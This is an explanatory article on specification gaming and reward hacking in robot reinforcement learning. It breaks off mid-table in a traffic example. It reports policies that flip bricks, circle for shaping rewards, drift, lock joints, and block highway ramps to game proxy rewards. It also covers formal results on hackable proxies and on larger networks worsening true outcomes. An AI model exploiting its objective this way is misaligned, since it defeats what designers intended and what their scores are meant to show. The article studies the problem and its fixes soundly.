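# Specification gaming and unanticipated skills in learned robot control

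## How robots learn to move, and what counts as an unanticipated behaviour

Learned robot control means training a robot's controller instead of writing it by hand. For legged robots the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a numerical score for each one, and adjusts itself so that later movements score higher. Most of this practice takes place in a simulator, where falls can't damage the robot. Engineers then copy the trained controller to the physical machine.

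The designers choose how movements are scored, and the training process finds movements that score highly. Sometimes it finds one that is useless for the designers' purpose, or one that does the job well in a way nobody had thought of. Researchers have described both since the 1990s.

### The training loop of one small walking robot

MicroDuck is an open-source two-legged robot, 25 cm tall and about 800 g, with 14 motorised joints in its legs, neck and head. Singh and Makhabel (2026) report figures for its entire training in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*.

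The controller receives 61 numbers, called observations, 50 times a second. They include how fast the body is rotating, which way gravity pulls relative to the body, the position and speed of every joint, the previous commands, and the speed and heading an operator has asked for. A neural network called the policy, which has roughly 197,000 adjustable weights, turns these observations into 14 motor commands, one target position per joint. During training, the software adds random variation to the commands so the robot keeps making slightly different movements.

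The simulator calculates how the joints, the body and the ground respond. It runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor, varying the foot friction, body mass, battery charge and motion sensor alignment from one copy to the next. This variation, called domain randomisation, is meant to stop the policy from relying on one exact setting. Singh and Makhabel also modelled the electrical limits of the motors, because a policy that trains with unlimited simulated strength comes to depend on strength that the real motors lack.

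After each step the simulator computes a reward, a weighted sum of measurements:

| Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 3.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 2.0 |
| Keeping the body upright | 3.5 |
| Staying near the default pose | 1.5 |
| Lifting the feet in alternation | 3.5 |
| Drifting sideways | −2.5 |
| Turning when it should go straight | −1.5 |
| Pushing a joint to its limit | −1.0 |
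| Slipping feet | −0.3 |
| Abrupt changes of command | −0.1, growing to −0.4 |
| Fast rotation of the trunk | −0.01 |

The lines on alternating feet and default pose shape the gait directly. Most of the others score results and leave the means open.

The goal of training is to increase the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. Here γ is 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%.

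Every 24 steps, roughly half a second of simulated time, the software pools the experience of all 4,096 copies and revises the weights. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. If an action led to more than the critic's estimate, the revision makes that action more likely in similar situations; if it led to less, the action becomes rarer. Write *A* for the surplus over the estimate, and ρ for the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, raises the average of

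min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* )

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, pushing it further gains nothing in that round, so one lucky batch cannot wreck a working gait. Five thousand such rounds take about two hours and cover some 491 million steps. A single robot moving in real time would need nearly 114 days.

The revision also includes a bonus for varied commands, which keeps the robot exploring, and a penalty for treating left and right differently. Nothing in it checks whether a movement is what the designers intended, so training reinforces any movement that scores well, including unintended ones.

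The last step is to run the policy on a physical robot, which engineers call sim-to-real transfer. Singh and Makhabel ran their experiments in simulation, at the rate the real MicroDuck would use. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with 4,096 simulated copies of a humanoid ran on the physical robot with no further training. They sent 50 commands a second, using only readings from a motion sensor and joint sensors.

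Transfer to a physical robot often takes several attempts. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which engineers use the physical robot to find errors in the simulator, correct them, and train again from the start. Short training times make this cycle bearable. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Seo and colleagues took 15 minutes to train humanoids to walk on rough ground while being pushed regularly.

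### What hand design leaves to the engineer

Earlier small bipeds, such as the ROBOTIS OP3, walked with hand-crafted gaits or programmed rhythm generators. With these methods, the engineer chooses both the goal and how the robot reaches it, including when each foot lifts, where it lands, and how the weight shifts over the standing leg. The robot may still fall, but it does so while attempting a movement the engineer specified.

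Many systems fall between fully programmed and fully learned control. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a policy for a simulated four-legged robot learns inside a loop where conventional software still generates the gait, places the feet and computes the joint commands. Seo and colleagues instead left more of the method to training by using fewer reward terms. Reward functions for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, some of which strictly prescribe how the robot should move. Theirs has fewer than ten and does not try to enforce a style of movement.

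*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with light-seeking robots that shows how the two approaches differ. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with simple physical robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known hand design steers such a robot towards a lamp by connecting each sensor to the opposite wheel. Watson and Ficici instead let an evolutionary algorithm set the connections. Such an algorithm copies and randomly varies the controllers that score best on a fitness function, which plays the role of the reward. Some of the resulting robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles.

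The spinning kept working at motor speeds too high for the hand-designed solution, was less affected by differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often, even though it looked wasteful. Watson and Ficici also found that the search produced spinning because a very large range of connection settings makes it work, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance that few settings provide.

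Engineers who choose the method themselves follow constraints that nobody has written down, but a controller learned through training doesn't have these constraints unless someone specifies them. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Martin Riedmiller recalls training a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. It held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plant's physicists had thought impossible, but it used coils meant for another purpose. No human designer would have used those coils, but the objective had not ruled them out. The mechanical strain alarmed the physicists enough that they asked the team never to do it again.

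### Gaming, skill and malfunction

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They include the choice of training environment in the specification, along with the reward, so a policy that exploits a fault in the simulator also counts as specification gaming.

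Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable. A robot arm that flipped a toy block over instead of stacking it is an undesirable example. Their desirable example is move 37, a play by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and helped to win the game. Where a solution falls depends on how correctly the designers specified the task. The optimisation is the same at both ends, so someone testing only whether a learning algorithm works can take the flipped block as a good sign. Krakovna and colleagues concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish" the two kinds of solution.

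Malfunction is easier to separate, because a malfunctioning policy scores badly on the designers' own measure. MicroDuck's main failure on slopes was sideways drift. Drift costs reward, so more training or a heavier penalty works against it. The robot also could not jump, because its motors were too weak, and no change to the reward would have helped. Gaming and unanticipated skill, by contrast, both show up in the training record as success. (Language models are harder to sort in this respect: Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind post's lead author, calls it a judgement whether a given case is gaming or lack of ability, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.)

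A workable test for behaviour that scores well is whether it serves the purpose behind the objective and still works outside the conditions of training. The light-seekers' spinning counts as an unanticipated skill by this test, because it got them to the lamp and worked on real hardware, across robots that differed from one another.

In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid towers that scored well by toppling over. The simulated physics was not at fault, since a real tower would topple too. But the creatures had not learned to travel, and a longer trial would have shown this because each tower could fall only once.

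The second question covers a different kind of case. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the designer wanted only forward motion, the slide achieves it, but it depends on a bug in the simulator and would not move a robot across a real floor. Failure outside training does not always mean the specification was bad, however. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) treats policies that learned the wrong goal despite a correct reward as a separate category.

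The test is hard to apply when the purpose is unclear, and experts disagree about the following case. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, from always to never. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot contact, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

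Years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues ran a similar search on a simulated humanoid, after removing the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet barely touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow-walker as an unexpected but valid solution, but Dharna and colleagues say the humanoid exploited a weakness of the environment and call the elbow-walker a similar exploit, even though Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers.

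An unexpected gait can reasonably be called a skill or specification gaming, depending on what the robot is for. Cully's team was looking for gaits like elbow-walking for a robot with broken feet, but gliding on the hips is useless for a humanoid that has to carry a box across a room. Designers can tell whether a behaviour is a skill or gaming if they write down the robot's purpose before they watch the video.

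### How cases come to light

Most of what we know about such behaviour comes from collections of stories. Krakovna started the best-known collection in 2018 with the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merged several lists and invited readers to send in more examples. The list includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". It held around 60 examples in April 2020 and more than 70 by the time of the AI Impacts interview. Publicity brings in new examples, and a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of the post reports a batch of submissions "as a result of the recent attention".

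Lehman and colleagues asked for submissions on mailing lists for researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. They received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Unlike Krakovna's list, theirs includes good surprises as well as hacks.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the idea to machine learning in general. Of its 26 anecdotes, ten come from the public record and 16 are new accounts from the scientists who ran the experiments. The new accounts include details that the original papers left out, but they rely on the scientists' memories. The organisers publicly called for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before. Only four of the 26 anecdotes concern robots or simulated bodies, and the rest are about games, language models,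 circuits and scientific research.

A collection like this can show that something is possible. One documented case of a robot walking on its elbows is enough to show that a robot can walk without using its feet. The hip-glider shows that this ability is not limited to one body or one algorithm, though the two searches were similar. Both looked for gaits across the whole range of foot contact, Cully's team with an evolutionary algorithm and Batra's with reinforcement learning.

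The counts of 70, 32 and 26 can't show how often unexpected behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many training runs they came from, and people have no reason to report a run that produces an ordinary walk. Dharna and colleagues may well be right to conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 solicited stories cannot establish it.

Reporting bias can also make surprises seem rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and that researchers tend to treat a gamed objective as a nuisance to fix before the real work begins. Many cases must have gone unreported for these reasons. They suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are, but note that the answers would still depend on what people chose to report.

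## Rewards that leave out part of what the designer wanted

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) wanted a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, but the arm flipped the brick instead.

The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Training with it got nowhere. An arm that starts out moving at random practically never stacks two bricks by accident, and when every attempt scores zero, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. The team therefore added smaller rewards for getting partway:

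| Situation | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers positioned around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

In the fullest version, the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick, and again as the held brick approached its place on the other brick. When trials began with both bricks on the table, only this version led to stacking.

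Popov and colleagues noted that a brick can reach the height in the 3 cm rule only if the arm is holding it. But in one version of the reward, the software measured from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as its bottom face.

When a brick sits on the table, its bottom face is at height zero. If the arm knocks the brick upside down, that face ends up a full brick's height above the table, so the reward goes up even though the arm hasn't lifted the brick. Flipping a brick takes a push in roughly the right place, whereas grasping it requires three fingers to close around it and hold on. Random movements therefore produce a flip much sooner than a grasp. Training makes the movements that led to the flip more common, so the arm keeps flipping the brick instead of learning to grasp it.

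Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are easy to miss until someone has watched the robot flip the brick.

Two other versions of the reward failed differently. With one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking, because any grip that raised the brick earned the same reward. With the other, the arm held the brick and never stacked it. Holding the brick earned a reward at every step, and putting it down ended that reward before the stacking reward began. A finished stack would have earned more, but the arm had never finished one, so it had experienced only the loss of the holding reward.

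Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid the partial rewards. They began each trial somewhere along a successful run by a controller they had already trained, so the arm often started close to a finished stack. The plain reward of 1 or 0 was then enough. This method removes the opportunity for the flip, but it needs a person or a program that can already do the task.

### Paying for progress

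Adding rewards for progress towards a goal is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to train a simulated rider that had to balance a bicycle and steer it to a distant goal. At first they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal and charged nothing for driving away. The rider went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. Part of every circle heads towards the goal, so every lap earned a reward. (The best-known case of this kind comes from a video game, CoastRunners, in which a boat circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes.)

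Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor from the training loop. Moving closer earns a bonus, and moving away costs a matching amount.

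Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every step along the row costs 1, reaching the goal from the last position earns 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Klassen first adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, and then replaces it with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. The totals come out as follows:

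| Reward | One step forward | One step back | Forward and back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus for forward steps only | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, each round trip earns 1, so a rider who shuttles back and forth for long enough earns more than one who rides to the goal. With potentials, a round trip gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping, because the rider still gets a bonus for each forward step but loses it on the way back.

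The same cancellation happens on any route. If the rider takes *T* steps from *s*₀ to *s*_T, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

As the run gets longer, the first part shrinks towards zero. The rest depends only on where the rider started, so it's the same for every policy and can't change which one is best.

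The γ in the formula matters when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer leaves it out, so the reward is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). A step forward then earns 3, and the step back loses 3 one step later, which counts as only 2.97. The rider gains 0.03 on every round trip. With γ included, the forward step earns 2.97 and the two steps cancel exactly.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that isn't a difference in potential, there are environments where adding it makes a worse policy optimal. To rule this out, the designer has to know something more about the environment.

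The theorem would have helped with the Lego arm. If the height bonus had been a difference in potential, flipping the brick would have earned it once instead of at every step, and stacking would have remained the best policy. But the theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so anything the designer left out of that reward is still missing after shaping.

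The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not find. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid and found that potentials sped up learning only marginally. With potentials, however, the results depended much less on how large the designer made each term, which makes the reward easier to tune.

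### A humanoid that would not stand still

A robot that walks on command usually has no goal to reach, so its reward measures how well it follows the command at every step. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid (1.91 m, 69 kg) and found two faults in rewards of this type.

The first problem was that Bora's policy crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. The reward for matching the commanded speed was exp(−*v*²/σ²), where *v* is the difference between the actual and commanded speeds and σ is 0.5 m/s. This bell-shaped curve is popular because it's smooth and never exceeds 1. But a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still gets exp(−0.04/0.25), or about 85%, of the reward for standing still.

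The low price of drifting is only part of the explanation, because standing still would still earn more if nothing else mattered. But other things do matter. Bora suggests, for example, that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. Write *g*(*v*) for all such side benefits, so that the robot's total is

*f*(*v*) = exp(−*v*²/σ²) + *g*(*v*)

The slope of the first term is −(2*v*/σ²) exp(−*v*²/σ²), which is zero when *v* is zero, so the slope of the total at a standstill is the slope of *g*. If that slope is positive, however small, drifting slightly earns more total reward than standing still.

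If the side benefit is only 0.2 for each metre per second, drifting at 0.02 m/s gains 0.004 and loses 0.0016. The net gain is largest at about 0.025 m/s, and a larger side benefit raises that speed.

Bora's remedy was to add a cost of 1.5 × |*v*|, which applies only when the robot should be standing. The graph of an absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so the cost rises at its full rate from the first millimetre per second:

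| Drift (m/s) | Lost from the bell curve | Absolute-value cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.30 |

At 0.2 m/s, the new penalty is about twice the old one, but at 0.01 m/s it is nearly 40 times as large. Standing still now earns more reward than any small drift, as long as the side benefit of drifting rises by less than 1.5 per metre per second. A taller bell curve would not have achieved this, because it would still be flat at its peak.

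With the added penalty, measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The formula predicts zero drift, and the difference may arise because it assumes training can set drift to any value, while a real balancing policy has to keep correcting itself. Bora gives no measured speed for the earlier policy, so it's unclear how large the improvement was.

### A waist stuck at its limit

The second fault came from a missing penalty. Bora had taken the reward from a configuration for a different robot, which turns using its hips, and removed the penalty on waist rotation for training on rough ground. The resulting policy kept the waist at its 45° limit on every step.

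A joint that no reward term covers still affects the score slightly, for instance by shifting the robot's weight. If turning the waist further always raises the score, even slightly, nothing stops the movement until the joint reaches its mechanical limit.

The problem was not visible in the training log. The twisted policy had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of trials, while the corrected policy had an average reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. An engineer choosing by these figures would have kept the twisted one. Its lower fall rate may reflect better balance, but it may also be luck, since Bora trained with a single random seed. Bora wanted the robot's torso to face the right way, but the reward had no term for that.

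A penalty that grows with the square of the angle would bring the waist back from its limit. Bora went further and made the waist angle part of the command. The policy now receives a target angle, which is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40°) to either side, and earns a reward for matching it. In a replay, a policy trained this way held a commanded angle of 34° to within about 6°. The change removes the fault and gives the robot a useful ability, but Bora could make it only after noticing the twist.

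### Revising rewards by trial and error

Engineers find and fix most such faults by writing a reward, training a policy, watching what it does, then changing the reward and training again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

The loop catches faults that show up in the tests the engineer runs, but a reward that passes with one learning algorithm can fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested the same rewards with several algorithms on a small grid-world task. With one reward, one algorithm reached a total score of about 232,000, while another reached 107 and had in effect learned nothing. For most pairs of algorithms, knowing which rewards worked well with one gave almost no information about which would work with the other. A team that updates its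 training software may therefore need to recheck its reward.

Sometimes a policy fails for reasons other than its reward. To get the humanoid to lift one leg, Bora rewarded it for copying a hand-drawn motion, but the policy kept both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the amount of random exploration. Each change improved the quantity it targeted, but none got the foot off the floor.

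The drawn motion was impossible, and checking its geometry at the start would have avoided all seven attempts. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied it would fall over. The reward also heavily penalised falling, so the best available policy was to imitate the motion roughly with both feet down. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the foot. Playing back the corrected motion without any learned policy kept the other foot in the air throughout.

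### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this loop. In Eureka, one such method, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several rewards as short programs. The software trains a policy with each reward and keeps the one whose policy performs best. It then gives the model a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes improved versions. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, eight rewards all ran without errors, but the policies trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

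The example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh. The paper compares six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight rewards. REvolve did best overall, and the other five methods performed about as well as one another.

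The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as giving the model advice on writing rewards or showing it the simulator's code. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four rounds of the conversation
- summarising the feedback
- scoring rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- judging each reward by the best policy saved during training instead of the last one, with "best" measured by that same reward

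Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Even as the policies improved, the rewards did not become more similar to the ones human designers had supplied with the tasks. Evidently, many different rewards can produce a high score on the same task.

A high score did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had moved as they expected. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but all nine flailed their way forward and the raters judged them unnatural. To find out whether the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies.

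Calling a behavior unnatural is a weak criticism on its own, because the light-seeking robots that spun in circles also looked unnatural, and they worked. The raters had also helped write the paper, so they knew what the study was designed to find. But rocking in place isn't walking. In another task, a policy meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. It still scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though the reward included a term for contact force.

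Most methods that automate this loop keep whichever reward produces the highest benchmark score, so the search doesn't select for anything the benchmark leaves out. Some methods instead have a language model judge images of the robot, but these did not reliably produce natural behaviour on the humanoid and patient-care tasks either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and what designers want will widen as the methods improve, unless they also optimise how the robot moves. Its experiments used only one model to write rewards, so they can't test that prediction.

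### How often careful designers get it wrong

None of these failures is a fault in the learning algorithm, so they could be seen as ordinary mistakes that a more careful designer would avoid. Bora, for example, removed the waist penalty by hand.

Booth and colleagues gave a much easier problem to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students. Participants wrote a reward for a character on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The character should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor.

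More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Nearly all the participants (97%) had added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry.

The usual cause was the same one that sent the bicycle in circles. Most participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match, without considering how the numbers add up over time. One of them chose these:

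| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though its ranking looks sensible. A character that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while one that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 per step.

Another participant described this problem, warning that the character would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The reward that participant submitted still gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and when the corners were far apart, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry.

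The participants had only an hour, and an engineer with a real robot would have longer. But a walking robot needs many more than four numbers, and few robot tasks come with a plain reward that already works. Published work has the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars and found "near-universal flaws". The researchers who designed those rewards had time to think, and in most cases reviewers read their work. Anyone training a robot should expect the first reward to be wrong and plan to watch the robot itself as well as its scores.

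## When better optimisation makes the real result worse

A reward that leaves out part of what the designer wants is a proxy, a computable stand-in for the real goal. A weak learner trained on a poor proxy may still do the real task reasonably well because it never finds the behaviour that the proxy rewards too highly. A stronger learner trained on the same reward may find that behaviour, and then more training makes the robot worse at its job.

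Researchers study this by writing two rewards for the same task, a proxy and a "true reward", whereas an engineer with a real robot has only the proxy. The researchers train the learner on the proxy and use the true reward only to measure the outcome.

### Which proxies are safe

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of an unsafe proxy. Write *P*(π) for the return that a policy π earns on the proxy, and *T*(π) for its return on the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies *a* and *b* with

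*P*(*a*) > *P*(*b*) and *T*(*a*) < *T*(*b*)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy *b* to another policy *a* raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 per room. Suppose it has only three policies to choose from:

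| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy counting the attic only | Proxy counting attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is also incomplete, but it is unhackable here because it scores the first two policies equally and never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

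The same two rewards become hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. If it cleans all three rooms one day in four and only the attic on the other days, its average proxy reward is 1.25, which is more than the 1 it gets for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. But its average true reward is 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets for cleaning those two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any stochastic policy (one that picks actions with some probability), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

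Unless the proxy reward and the true reward rank policies identically, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. This happens because a return adds up the reward for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to the policy's action probabilities can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not prevent the problem, because small shifts are still possible among them.

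Training software adds random variation to a robot's commands, so its policies are stochastic, and almost any practical reward for such policies is hackable. This is a weak warning, because a reward counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies wrongly, even policies that no training run would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Why the true reward can rise first

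*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same visit counts to explain why a bad proxy often helps at first. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.)

Suppose a cleaning robot has six minutes to divide between a hall and a kitchen. Each minute is worth 1 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen, but the designer has swapped the two numbers in the proxy. The robot starts out idle, and training changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it adds two minutes in the hall for each minute in the kitchen.

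| Stage of training | Hall (min) | Kitchen (min) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six minutes in use | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| End | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

While the robot has idle time, both rewards rise, because any cleaning is better than none. Once it spends all six minutes cleaning, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the kitchen to the hall, and each minute moved adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward. Stopping training at that point would keep the true reward at its peak of 8, but an engineer who sees only the proxy would miss the peak, because the proxy keeps rising to 12.

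### Larger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the damage from a flawed reward depends on the learner's capability. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments. Some gave a consideration too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity but in only part of a road network. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000.

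| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to control blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

They also varied capability in three other ways. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm there. In traffic, letting the cars control their acceleration more finely left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, slightly lowered the true reward too.

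The clearest abrupt change involved a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalised long commutes, and the proxy rewarded high average speed instead:

*P* = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)/*n* and *T* = −(*t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ)/*n*

where *v* is each car's speed and *t* its travel time. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

An invented example shows why stopping is rewarded. Suppose nine cars are on a kilometre of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 m/s, even counting the stopped car as zero. But once that car has waited ten minutes, the average travel time is 96 seconds, and the car is still on the ramp. The drop may be sudden because a car either merges or doesn't.

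Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would miss them. The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even in policies that had gone wrong.

The blood-glucose result is more debatable, because many patients would call the outcome an improvement. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting the savings from avoided emergency visits.

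Two years later, in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained new policies in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments. They swapped the two glucose rewards, making health the goal and cost the proxy. In all three environments, training on the proxy produced a far worse true reward than an ordinary, unoptimised policy did. This confirms that the proxies are dangerous, but it does not test the thresholds because they did not vary network size.

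### Correlation with ordinary behaviour

Nearly every proxy is unsafe under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so it can't separate a sensible proxy from a silly one. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour, such as people driving, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy, and picks a quantity that correlates with the goal there. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, greater than zero, across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

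A simplified version of the traffic problem shows how a good correlation can fail. The last three columns give the share of time that three policies spend in each situation:

| Situation | Proxy reward | True reward | Ordinary driving | Always blocking | Easing congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Traffic is congested | −1 | −1 | 49% | 0% | 19% |
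| A car blocks the ramp | 2 | −5 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

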